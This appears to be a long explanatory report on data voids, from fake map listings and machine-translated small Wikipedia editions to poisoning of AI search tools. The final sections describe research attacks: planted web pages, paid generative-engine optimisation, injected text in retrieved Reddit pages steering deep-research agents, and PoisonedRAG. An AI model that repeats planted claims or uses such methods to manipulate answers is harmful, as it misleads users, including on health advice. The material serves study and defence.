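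The restaurants in the table were mostly real. Fraudsters took over their listings, or created listings for places that weren't on the map yet, and sent customers to an ordering site. Customers still got their food, but the site charged a commission. When a restaurant had no listing of its own, the fraudsters' listing had no competing content, much as there is none for a dead person's name before the family publishes a notice.

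Abusive locksmiths and similar services were most common in large metropolitan areas such as New York, Chicago and Houston, where customers are concentrated. But in West Harrison, a suburban community north of New York City, 83.3% of search results for locksmiths were abusive, compared with 15.6% in the city.

West Harrison is a poor guide to small places in general, however, because it was the worst-affected place in the data. When a place has only a handful of results, chance alone will sometimes make nearly all of them bad and sometimes none, so the most extreme place on any such list is likely to be small. A better test would compare all the small towns with all the large cities. West Harrison is also close enough to New York that fraudsters who work in the city can add it with little extra effort.

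The clearest factor was a shortage of competing listings, since a small community has few honest locksmiths. Few people could complain before calling, because hardly anyone hires a locksmith often enough to know the local ones. A low cost per niche was less of a factor, because Google mailed a card with a code to the address of each new business. Fraudsters found ways around this, but the researchers think it explains why there were far fewer fake listings than fake social network accounts in a similar period. Google also stopped about 85% of the abusive registrations before they appeared on the map, and half of the rest lasted less than nine days.

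All of these figures count only the abusive listings that Google caught. Any it missed were counted as honest, so the true shares could be higher. The researchers had no practical way to estimate how much higher, because checking even one locksmith would have meant hiring him.

The data are also more than a decade old. New abusive listings peaked in June 2015 and declined after Google introduced a new defence in July. UC San Diego's *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* describes further changes, including a ban on registering businesses in bulk at most addresses and extra checks on any business that claims to have moved an implausible distance.

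## Why were small-language Wikipedias filled with machine-made text?

Google employs people to hunt for fake locksmiths, but Wikipedia depends on volunteers. Each of its more than 340 language editions has its own volunteers, who set most of the rules and do nearly all the checking. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the servers, is mostly not involved in either. This works well in English, but several smaller languages ended up with an encyclopedia made largely of text that no fluent speaker had read. Most of the people who added that text were trying to help.

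### How volunteers guard an edition

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and every edit goes onto a public list of recent changes. Volunteers called patrollers check this list and undo bad edits. Each edition's editors choose administrators, who can delete pages and block accounts. Filters check each edit before the site saves it, and can warn the editor or refuse the change. Other software estimates how likely each edit is to be vandalism. On English Wikipedia, a bot called ClueBot NG automatically undoes the most obvious cases.

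These safeguards work less well when few editors read the language. A patroller who knows no Greenlandic will notice an article replaced with English obscenities, but not an added paragraph of gibberish that looks like Greenlandic. Two active editors are too few for a meaningful election or a debate about whether to allow machine translation. A filter that looks for telltale English phrases catches nothing in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Scoring software learns from edits that people have undone, so if nobody undoes the bad ones, it learns to rate them as fine. Wikimedia's newer models work in any language because they ignore the words and look at things like how much text changed, so they can't tell good Greenlandic from bad.

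Ordinary readers also correct mistakes. Suppose each reader who knows the language has a 1% chance of fixing a particular error. The chance that the error remains after R such readers is 0.99ᴿ, which is 95% for five readers and under 1% for 500.

The number of articles per active user roughly shows how stretched an edition is. The English figures below are from Statista and are several years old, but the others are recent. Waray is another Philippine language.

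| Edition | Articles | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.2 million | 126,000 | 49 |
| Croatian | 237,000 | 1,034 | 229 |
| Waray | 1.27 million | 80 | 15,800 |
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 245 | 25,000 |

An active user is anyone who has edited in the past month, even someone who fixed one comma or can't read the language, so the small editions are probably worse off than the table suggests.

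### Six million articles in Cebuano

One man's software wrote most of the Cebuano articles. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish linguist, had been writing articles by hand when he saw bots producing very short ones and thought he could do better (Phiddian, 2025, *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*). His program, Lsjbot, doesn't use a language model. It takes facts from online databases and inserts them into a few hundred sentence templates. In the template "X is a Y that belongs to the Z family", for example, it fills in lion, mammal and cat. It then adds an information box, categories and links, according to Vice's *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*.

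Johansson chose Cebuano because it is his wife's native language, and she helped him write the templates. He isn't fluent in it. The Cebuano Wikipedia had about 30,000 articles at the end of 2012. By August 2017 it had five million, mostly about species and places, and only the English edition was larger.

At one point in 2014 the bot was making about 10,000 articles a day across several editions. At one minute per article, 21 volunteers would have needed eight hours to check a day's output. Checking all 6.1 million Cebuano articles at that speed would take today's active users more than 400 hours each.

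Volunteers found grammatical errors in many of the pages, and some factual errors. A mistake in a template appears in every article that uses it, which could be hundreds of thousands, but someone can fix every copy by correcting the template and running the bot again. Text from a language model has no template, so an editor has to find each error individually.

Johansson had hoped that a large encyclopedia would attract a "critical mass" of readers and editors, who would then improve it. They didn't come. Phiddian reports that the Cebuano edition gets tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines, compared with more than 100 million for English Wikipedia. Taking 50,000 as the figure, the average Cebuano article gets one view from the Philippines every ten years. An error that one reader in a hundred would fix could then be expected to last a thousand years. (Cebuano speakers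 abroad would shorten that somewhat.)

Johansson ran the same bot in Swedish and Waray. Swedish editors agreed to it and later changed their minds, while Waray editors never reached a consensus. A 2017 proposal to close the Cebuano edition failed because, according to Statista, the content broke no Wikipedia policy. The Philippine Wikimedia community strongly opposed a 2018 proposal to delete everything in that edition, including the few articles written by people. Lsjbot has been largely inactive since 2021, partly because of these arguments, Johansson says.

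People compare editions by their number of articles, so editors could climb a ranking by adding more, though nobody was making money from this. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine editions, told Phiddian that the bots set off a "race to the bottom" in which editors valued quantity over quality. The Tagalog edition grew to about 80,000 articles, and Lim and his colleagues have since cut it to about 51,000 because they couldn't maintain so many short ones.

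English Wikipedia had done much the same thing years earlier. In 2002 a program called rambot turned US census data into short articles, and most of the site's articles on American towns and counties began that way. But a stub about a town in Ohio had thousands of potential editors who lived nearby and wrote in English, while Cebuano speakers were much less likely to visit an article about a mountain in Norway, let alone expand it.

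### Twenty thousand articles in mock Scots

Scots is a close relative of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. In August 2020 a Reddit post drew attention to an American teenager who had written at least 20,000 articles for Scots Wikipedia, more than a third of the total, without speaking the language. He had started at about age 12, often taking an English article and swapping in words from an online dictionary. A Quartz reporter described the result as "English with a put-on Scottish accent".

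He did this by hand, so the case shows what a lack of oversight can allow even without machine-made text. One boy with plenty of spare time could write more than all the edition's Scots speakers, and for years none of them stopped him.

Outsiders had noticed problems with the edition even before he joined. In 2008 the literary editor of a Scottish newspaper called it "an absolute parody at worst". Somebody later proposed closing it, believing it was a practical joke. But some critics had contempt for Scots itself. A Conservative politician called the edition a "cheap attempt at creating a language", while the director of the Dictionary of the Scots Language took its growth as proof that such people were wrong. That probably made it harder to take complaints about the grammar seriously.

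The teenager apologized, and Scots speakers and editors from other wikis reviewed his work and deleted most of it. The edition has shrunk from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to 34,000. The publicity also brought some expert help it had lacked, including an approach from the director of the Scots Language Centre, who wanted to build on the existing work. The edition still has only three administrators.

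### Greenlandic is purged, then closed

Greenlandic has about 57,000 speakers, but almost none of them wrote for Greenlandic Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study the language, took over the edition in about 2021 and began by deleting almost everything. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles. Many had pasted in machine translations, and one article gave the population of Canada as 41.

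Greenlandic expresses in one long word what English takes a sentence to say, so software that gets one part wrong can produce a word that doesn't exist but still looks right to somebody who doesn't know the language. Eurac Research's *Greenland* mentions that even legal documents in Greenland are often in Danish, so good Greenlandic text is scarce outside Wikipedia too.

The deletions removed the nonsense but didn't attract any writers. In 2025 the Language Committee, a volunteer group that advises on opening and closing editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. Its reasons appear in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers discuss matters affecting all the wikis. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The machine-made ones, produced first with experimental translators and later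 with tools such as Google Translate, often contained nonsense that "could misrepresent the language".

When an edition closes, its articles normally move to the Wikimedia Incubator, a site for testing new editions, so that speakers can start again if enough of them want to. Closing an edition with no community and few good articles does little harm. Closing the Cebuano edition would have done more, because people had written some of its articles and most of the facts in the others were correct.

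### How much machine translation is there elsewhere?

Volunteers working on four African-language Wikipedias told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language closely related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions.

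Neither figure is precise. The African estimates are the impressions of people who correct bad articles. They could easily overestimate how common such articles are, but they are also among the few people able to judge. The Inuktitut figure excludes the shortest pages and includes pages that were only partly machine-made. The magazine was looking for a problem, so it may have picked badly affected editions. Even if the true shares were half as large, readers of those editions would often read text that nobody had checked.

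Wikipedia's own translation tool makes it easy to add machine-translated text. It drafts an article and can warn or stop an editor who tries to publish too much of the draft unchanged. It can measure how many words the editor changed, but not whether the changes improved the text. English Wikipedia allows only experienced editors to publish with the tool. A small edition could adopt the same rule, but it might not have any experienced editors.

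Very little of this was manipulation. Johansson wanted to help his wife's language, and the Scots teenager seems to have thought he was helping too. These editions lacked anyone who could read the text and had time to object. A spammer could have taken advantage of this too, but there was little money in it.

### Croatian administrators take control

A 2021 Wikimedia Foundation assessment found that a group of administrators had controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and had deliberately slanted it towards far-right nationalism, including revisionist accounts of the Holocaust. They blocked editors who objected and manipulated the edition's elections, in part with fake accounts.

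A small electorate takes fewer fake accounts to swing. In 2014 fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month to Croatian Wikipedia. If 12 editors vote for a candidate and 16 vote against, five fake accounts can reverse the result. With 120 votes for and 160 against, it takes 41.

More administrators would not have helped, because the existing ones were the problem and could use their blocking and deletion powers against anyone who tried to correct an article. Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian speakers can read one another's languages, so they might have supplied more critics. But each language has its own edition, and there is a fourth in Serbo-Croatian, so the people best able to object were mostly working on other editions. International media began reporting on the bias in 2013, and outsiders took most of a decade to remove the people responsible.

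Croatian Wikipedia has many more editors than the Cebuano edition, which would have been easier to take over but has hardly any readers to influence. Manipulators with a political aim seem likely to prefer mid-sized editions, which have few enough editors to overcome and enough readers to be worth the effort. Similarly, spammers who face stiff competition for the most valuable queries can be expected to start with less valuable ones.

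Size isn't complete protection either. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven people from mainland China after investigating a user group on the Chinese edition. Twelve others lost their administrative rights, including four of the ten most active administrators. Chinese has over a billion speakers, but the Chinese government blocks Wikipedia, so the edition has far fewer potential editors than the number of speakers suggests.

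### English Wikipedia gets the same text and deletes it

English Wikipedia has received a lot of AI-written text, possibly more than smaller editions. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) ran two detectors on newly created articles, set to wrongly flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT's underlying model existed. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles from August 2024, and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian ones. If busy editions were safer from the start, English, the busiest of the four, should have had the lowest share.

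Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* found a similar share among articles by students and others in its training programmes. A detector flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, and none of those dated from before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing by mistake. By late 2025, one estimate attributed about 20% of new articles and drafts across English Wikipedia to AI.

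That 20% measures what people submit, including drafts that reviewers will reject, so it isn't comparable with the African editions' 40% to 60%, which describes what is in the encyclopedia. In April 2025, Phiddian reported estimates that 1% to 5% of Wikipedia's content was AI text. If 20 of every 100 submissions were AI-written, for example, and volunteers removed 90% of those and 20% of the others, two AI articles and 64 human ones would remain, and AI's share would fall to 3%. If nobody removed anything, the share would stay at 20%, and it would stay far higher where most submissions are machine translations.

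English Wikipedia's editors have also changed their rules to delete articles faster. An ordinary deletion debate lasts about a week, far longer than it takes to generate an article. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes a rule adopted in August 2025 that lets a single administrator delete an AI-generated article at once if it meets certain criteria. Typical grounds are a chatbot's reply left in the text or references that don't exist.

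In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors voted 44 to 2 to ban using language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to tidy their own prose, and to translate from another edition if they check the result. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as a "purely human-written corpus". Only 46 people voted, so a small edition could easily pass the same rule, but it would have trouble finding people to enforce it.

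Enforcement is slow. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for AI text, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview published on 21 October 2026 that they no longer rely on spotting stock phrases. They check editors' histories and whether each citation supports its sentence, because AI text now often cites a real source but misreports it. The project gives the example of an article about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, in which an AI-written passage cited real German and French publications that were off the subject. The French one was about a different creature. English Wikipedia has volunteers who will check a French source about a beetle, but an article that obscure is a thin niche even in the busiest edition, and presumably others like it haven't been caught.

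Detectors don't remove the need for this, since a high score alone isn't grounds for speedy deletion. 林 (2026) adds in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report on the interview, that the Chinese edition has its own cleanup pages, though some are still placeholders.

Well-intentioned projects have added errors to the English Wikipedia too. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays contributors a monthly stipend to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*, editors found new errors in some of the translations. A draft about a French noble family cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but when Lebleu looked it up, the page didn't discuss them. Editors responded with new policies and restricted several of the translators, whereas the same errors in Inuktitut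 would probably have gone uncorrected.

Machine-made text can also enter Wikipedia through the sources it cites. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the news outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia's contributors evidently hadn't noticed that the sites were machine-made. Wikimedia and Next are now working together on the problem. Next has listed roughly 20,000 such sites in French, and few small languages have a news outlet with enough staff to compile a similar list.

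### What worked

Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland, has only a few hundred speakers, less than a hundredth as many as Greenlandic, but its Wikipedia is in much better condition. MIT Technology Review reports that it has more than 6,000 articles and that a fluent speaker has copy-edited each one. Local schools use it. The people running it belong to a language association that was already working to revive Inari Saami, and they care more about quality than about the number of articles. So an edition can do well with very few speakers if it has an organized group of them willing to read everything, which the Greenlandic edition never had.

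Paying somebody can also help. The National Library of Scotland hired Susan Ross in 2017 to develop the Scottish Gaelic edition, part-time for a year. She had learned Gaelic as a teenager and had a doctorate in Gaelic studies, so an edition evidently doesn't need native speakers if it has competent ones. The National Library of Wales has used AI to help produce Welsh articles under the supervision of people who can check them. The Welsh edition gets about 2.7 million hits a month, more than any other Welsh-language website, so there is a decent chance that a reader who can correct a mistake there will see it.

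Most small editions have no library supporting them and rely on patrols shared across wikis. The Small Wiki Monitoring Team watches recent changes on many small editions at once. Volunteers known as global sysops can delete pages and block accounts on wikis with few administrators, and stewards can act on any wiki that has none available. The patrols work well against vandalism that is obvious in any language, such as blanked pages and advertising links. They can also catch a spammer who posts the same link in forty editions, which the editors of any one edition might take for an odd edit. They do little about bad grammar, because the patrollers can't read most of the languages.

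Wikipedia editions can also share some software. In October 2026 every edition got a tool, added to English Wikipedia two weeks earlier, that warns people when they paste text containing a major chatbot's hidden metadata. The metadata is the same in every language, so the tool needs no local experts. But it only warns people, and it won't detect text from an ordinary machine translator.

### Is a bad translation better than none?

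Johansson and Lim both defend automation, up to a point. Lsjbot "doesn't invent anything", Johansson told Phiddian, and Lim agrees that the underlying facts are true even where the translation is poor. A Cebuano speaker with weak English can learn from a clumsy page which family a plant belongs to. Short articles may also encourage people to write, since correcting a bad sentence is less daunting than starting a page. There are also some advantages to the bot not choosing subjects by how fashionable they are. Heather Ford's team at the University of Technology Sydney compared how the English and Cebuano editions cover Australia, and found that the English articles concentrated more on cities and the Cebuano articles more on natural features.

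Under English Wikipedia's translation guidance, an unedited machine translation is "worse than nothing". One reason is that readers can't tell which pages to trust. People learning a threatened language may copy its mistakes, and language models learn from the same pages. Holwerda (2026), a professional translator with more than 15 years' experience, argues in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* that translation requires knowledge of both cultures and can't be reduced to replacing words.

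Pasted translations are also less useful now that readers can make their own. A browser can produce a rough version of an English article in seconds if the software supports the reader's language. That version is based on the current article and will improve as the software does, and the reader will know that a machine wrote it. A translation pasted into Wikipedia in 2019 has none of these advantages. If the software doesn't support the language, there is no machine translation to paste in either. Saved copies still help people who read offline and people who search in their own language and would otherwise find nothing, but both groups would be better served if the page were clearly marked as unchecked.

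Template articles are easier to justify, because software can't make them for a reader on request until a speaker has written the sentences. A fluent speaker can check a few hundred templates in perhaps a week, which even a tiny community can manage, and after that the main risk is errors in the database. Lsjbot might have had a better reputation if Cebuano speakers had chosen the subjects. An early version of their edition, made by another bot, consisted mostly of articles about French communes, which Lim found embarrassing.

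## How do AI search tools answer when only a few pages exist?

An AI search tool's answer can look much the same whether it draws on fifty good sources or on one page that somebody made up last week. A reader who opens a bad article in a small Wikipedia edition can at least see that it is two lines long and has no sources, but an AI search tool reads pages like that for the user and returns a few paragraphs of fluent prose.

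### From a question to an answer

AI search tools generally work in four steps, which Liu and colleagues describe in their study of AI search citations. The tool first rewrites the user's question as one or more search queries. A search engine then returns pages that match them. Next, the tool scores those pages for relevance and credibility and keeps a few. Finally, a language model writes an answer from the remaining pages, usually with links. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

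Guerra and colleagues describe a parent who asks whether Ulvexa, a supplement recommended in a parents' forum, is safe for a child. The only pages about Ulvexa come from the person who invented the name. Any sensible rewriting of the question keeps the word "Ulvexa", so the search engine returns little besides those pages. The scoring step has no better page to prefer. It could still reject the inventor's pages for falling below a minimum standard, but if it doesn't, the language model will answer the parent using only the inventor's claims.

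If the parent had asked about vitamin D, the search engine would have found medical sites, the scoring would probably have favoured them, and everything else the model read would have contradicted one seller's exaggerations.

The parent might also have been better off with ordinary search results. A search for Ulvexa would have shown one enthusiastic page followed by misspellings and unrelated businesses, and nothing from a hospital or health agency. Guerra and colleagues argue that a written answer hides these signs. Its links show what the tool found, but users learn what it failed to find only if the model mentions it.

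### One page on each of 56 subjects

The experiment with the made-up Mandate Skew Index measured how often this happens. Its 56 topics imitated the five kinds of data void that Golebiewski and boyd described. One planted page, for instance, tied the false claim that small aircraft are always red to a real air show in Singapore. The experiment asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in three tones, which produced 504 answers. Of these, 144 cited the planted page, 5 repeated its contents without a link, and 7 listed it as a source without using it. The 31% success rate includes all three groups.

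Every question contained the invented term or claim, because Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already persuaded the user to ask about it. The results don't apply to a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children and has never heard of Ulvexa.

The site that hosted a page mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. They put 20 of the pages on their established website, 21 on new sites they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites they left for search engines to discover.

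| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 135 answers about the last group of topics contained anything from the planted pages. Even a page with no rivals can be left out if the search engine hasn't found it. This hinders spammers who want to open a new site for every niche, though one established site can hold thousands of pages.

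The wording of the page seemed to matter much less. The researchers wrote 46 of the pages with features that make tools more likely to cite a page in ordinary searches, and the other 10 without them. The difference in success was not significant, and the data rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, though not a smaller effect. Wording probably helps a page compete with other pages, and these pages had few competitors.

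Planted claims worked best when attached to a recent event and worst when the question already assumed a conspiracy. The researchers suggest that loaded questions may trigger the models' safeguards, but they didn't test that. When they attached one topic to a heavily covered story, the release of the Epstein files, the planted page turned up in only one of nine answers. This is a hint at most, since it comes from a single topic. Differences between individual topics accounted for about 37% of the variation that the measured factors couldn't explain.

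### Does it help to sound doubtful?

Asking sceptically did not clearly protect users from the planted page. It turned up in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Sceptical questions produced more warnings. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, only 40 (26.8%) included any hedge, such as a remark that no other source confirmed the claim. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. Planted content therefore appeared without a warning in 25% of all answers to neutral questions and about 15% of all answers to sceptical ones. A doubtful tone is still worth using, although some answers will present invented claims as fact.

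Repeating a persuader's vocabulary in a question may make the manipulation more likely to succeed. Adding two more phrases from the planted page to each neutral question raised the success rate from 29–32%, depending on the tool, to 38–39%. Someone who has just read a post about Ulvexa is likely to ask about it in the post's words.

### Posting where the tools already look

Most people who want to influence an answer don't own an established website, but they can open an account on someone else's. To find out which sites AI search tools cite, Liu and colleagues asked ten Chinese and American tools the same questions and collected 17,211 citations. The share of citations that went to a tool's 20 most-cited sites ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites. Neither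 opening an account nor posting was very difficult on 15 of them.

If an AI search tool draws mostly on twenty sites, a subject those sites rarely cover is thin for that tool, even if many people write about it elsewhere.

For the main experiment, the researchers published articles on nine platforms about each of three topics. One was the invented concept that 8 of the 10 tools cited within a week, and another was an invented product. The third was an already widely discussed matter of opinion, so the researchers included distinctive phrases and figures in those articles that they could look for in the answers.

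The reported citation rates count each tool's answers only from the day it first cited the articles. This avoids penalizing tools that are slow to notice new pages, but it also leaves out every tool that never cited the articles. The last column below is a rough estimate of the share of answers that cited them across all ten tools and seven days, assuming the 1,004 answers collected that week divide evenly among the three topics.

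| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers citing them, after a tool's first citation | Answers citing them, all tools, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | about 39% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | about 9% |
| Opinion already discussed | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | about 5% |

After the first citation, the invented concept did about three times as well as the opinion topic. Over the whole week, it did about eight times as well, because most of the tools never cited the opinion articles.

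Liu and colleagues warn that the topic, the amount of competition and the purpose of the questions all changed together, so the lack of competing pages may not explain the whole difference. Nobody had written about the invented product either, yet it did much worse than the concept. One possible reason is that the questions about the concept asked for a definition, which only the researchers' articles could supply, whereas the questions about the product asked how it compared with others and whether to buy it. Real products and their reviews could help answer those questions. The competition a page faces depends on what the user asks as well as on the subject.

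An answer can cite a page without repeating its claims. After the first citation, the articles' distinctive phrases and figures appeared in 32.2% of answers about the invented concept, 4.7% of those about the product and 3.5% of those about the opinion topic.

The researchers repeated the test on ten more invented topics, including foods, places and forms of entertainment, with only three posts for each. Nine of the topics appeared in at least one tool's answers, and 32.4% of all answers cited the posts. These topics were harmless and new, like the 56 that Guerra and colleagues invented, so nobody was trying to correct them.

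The choice of platform made a large difference. For five obscure places, the researchers put one article on a platform the tools often cited and a matching article on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform always appeared in answers sooner. The other platforms needed at least 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citations in a week. This fits the other study, in which the unsubmitted sites failed completely. An empty niche is easy to fill only for someone who can publish where the tool already searches.

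Posting more articles increased citations, but not proportionately. Across the ten tools, topics with one article on a popular platform received 24 citations, and topics with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. Each article count used a different invented topic, so the comparison is rough.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted all the articles on the eleventh day, but ByteDance's Doubao and other tools were still citing them four days later. Even after a false page is deleted, its contents may remain in AI answers for a while.

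### A trade in answers

Generative engine optimisation (GEO), which some marketers call answer engine optimisation, is the practice of shaping or placing content so that AI search tools cite or repeat it. Aggarwal and colleagues, who coined the term GEO, showed that rewriting a page the search engine had ranked fifth could more than double its presence in AI answers. Much GEO is harmless or even helpful, as when a manufacturer publishes a clear list of specifications. It becomes manipulation when a business invents the reviews, the experts or the product.

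Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised GEO or something close to it, with entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. They bought one service for $14, choosing a nonexistent medical imaging technique as the subject. They paid at 18:16, and by 18:44 the seller had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details the researchers had made up. None of the ten AI search tools had returned those details before the purchase.

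That was one purchase, one subject and one tool, so it doesn't show how often such services work, but it does show that the price can be very low. At $14 a subject, a business that earns $10 from each extra customer recovers the cost if an answer brings in two. However, the researchers paid for an entirely empty subject, and a seller would presumably have to do much more to place a client in answers about a subject such as the best running shoes.

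Chinese state television featured a similar purchase in its annual consumer-rights programme on 15 March 2026. According to China Media Project (2026), the broadcast used a nonexistent wearable device, the Apollo-9, to show a national audience the dangers of AI. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that an industry insider bought GEO software online and entered absurd specifications for the device, a smart band. The software wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fake customer feedback and a fake first place in an industry ranking, and posted two of them. Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. It relied on one of the posted articles, praised the band's "quantum entanglement sensing" and recommended it to middle-aged and older users.

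The insider asked for the band by name, so no honest page could compete. A shopper would be more likely to ask which smart band to buy, and many honest pages cover that. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a newspaper investigation published in June, reports that some AI platforms listed the band for that kind of question too. It also describes an obscure brand of baijiu, the Chinese spirit, whose articles on small websites gave it the top overall score, ahead of the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye. Several AI platforms then included it in their top-ten lists.

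These cases fit poorly with the idea that only subjects with little written about them are vulnerable, since few products attract more Chinese writing than baijiu. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions an American example, a researcher's fake deodorant brand that ChatGPT recommended over real ones. "The ten best" may still be a thin topic in these markets, because serious publications seldom score and rank every brand, while marketers do it constantly. But the reports give few details about the questions, the number of attempts or the other sources, and failed attempts rarely make the news.

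The investigation found that the Chinese trade had carried on after the broadcast and that the publicity had brought it new attention. Sellers had mostly changed how they described their work, from influencing AI answers to improving how accurately models understand a brand. The most eager buyers were small and new brands that couldn't afford advertising on large platforms, and makers of health products and cosmetics, which have high profit margins. Sellers tested their work by asking an AI tool about the client's products before and after doing it. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google has since extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers.

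### The champion's later career

Thomas Germain spent no money on a web page presenting himself as a top hot-dog eater, and he says in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that it took 20 minutes. The page described a made-up championship in South Dakota and ranked him above several colleagues, some of them also made up. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Google's tools repeated the claim but Anthropic's Claude did not. The tools evidently differ, but one test is not enough to rank them.

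Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reported that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the subject. That made the subject easy to dominate, but almost nobody would have seen the result if Germain had kept quiet about it. The same was true of most of the subjects the two research teams invented. Manipulators need a question that people already ask and nobody has answered well, unless they tell people what to search for, as the Wayfair conspiracy theorists did.

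Once Germain's story became news, there were plenty of pages about the hoax. In a comment on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, a reader quoted an answer from xAI's Grok that described the original page as deliberately fake but still began by calling Germain the reigning, "self-proclaimed" champion. News coverage can therefore fill a void with corrections, though Germain suspects that it also lent his claim some weight, and most invented supplements will never get any coverage.

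### One busy page

Crowded subjects have a weakness of their own, which Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, investigated at Cornell Tech. A deep-research agent is an AI search tool that runs many searches for one question and writes a long report. You might expect all that searching to dilute any one bad page, but it also gives the page more chances to appear. If each search has a 10% chance of returning a page, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

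1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

One study tested three open-source agents on 176 questions in 11 topic groups. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where users create the content. The same few pages came back for many questions, and one video turned up for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

The researchers then picked the discussion page that came up most often in each group and added about 13 words recommending something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. Their software added the words to the search results before the agent received them, so nothing was posted online. The agents received the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and 38% to 51% of the reports in those runs named the fictitious thing. Across all runs, including those in which the page never came up, 22% to 37% of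 reports named it.

Unlike the lone page about Ulvexa, this route doesn't require an empty subject. Hundreds of people discuss Austin's restaurants, but agents that search widely may still read only a few pages, so the attacker just needs a page that they read repeatedly.

For the same reason, the attack did badly in the two groups of questions about dietary supplements. Hardly any discussion page came up for more than one question, so there was no good place to add the words, and the agents almost never received them. Zhang and colleagues describe these as niche topics, but their result doesn't show that niches are harder to manipulate in general, because they only altered existing pages that agents already retrieved. A niche may have no page that comes up often enough to be a good target, yet still have plenty of room for a new one.

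The supplement results changed when the team tested one agent on a larger set of 460 questions, taken from online communities, about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. The agent received the altered text for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a nonexistent compound for 10%. That rate is lower than for most of the earlier groups, but it is high for advice about people's health.

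They ran this second test because of events on Reddit. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported on 3 June that the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell many of them for uses that regulators haven't approved. The moderators said sellers were posting disguised ads so that AI chatbots would pick them up.

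404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes an example from a Reddit moderator. Someone asked for cholesterol advice in a thread that included screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses. After others had replied, the poster added a link to the app, saying people kept asking. The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and that bots wrote some of the comments. Reddit told 404 Media that it has been removing inauthentic content for 20 years and that such tactics can backfire.

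The moderators are well placed to recognize advertising in their own forum, but they can't see whether it changed any chatbot's answers, and nobody has published a measurement of that. The forum is large and active, but the compounds discussed there are obscure. Few doctors have written about most of them, so an agent searching for information may find mainly posts by enthusiasts and sellers.

### Getting in and being believed

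PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that Zhang and colleagues summarize, showed the basic weakness before these tools were widespread. It planted a small number of texts in a system's document collection to make the system give chosen answers to chosen questions. Such research assumes that the attacker can add texts to the collection. On the open web anyone can publish, and the hard part is getting a search engine to return the page.

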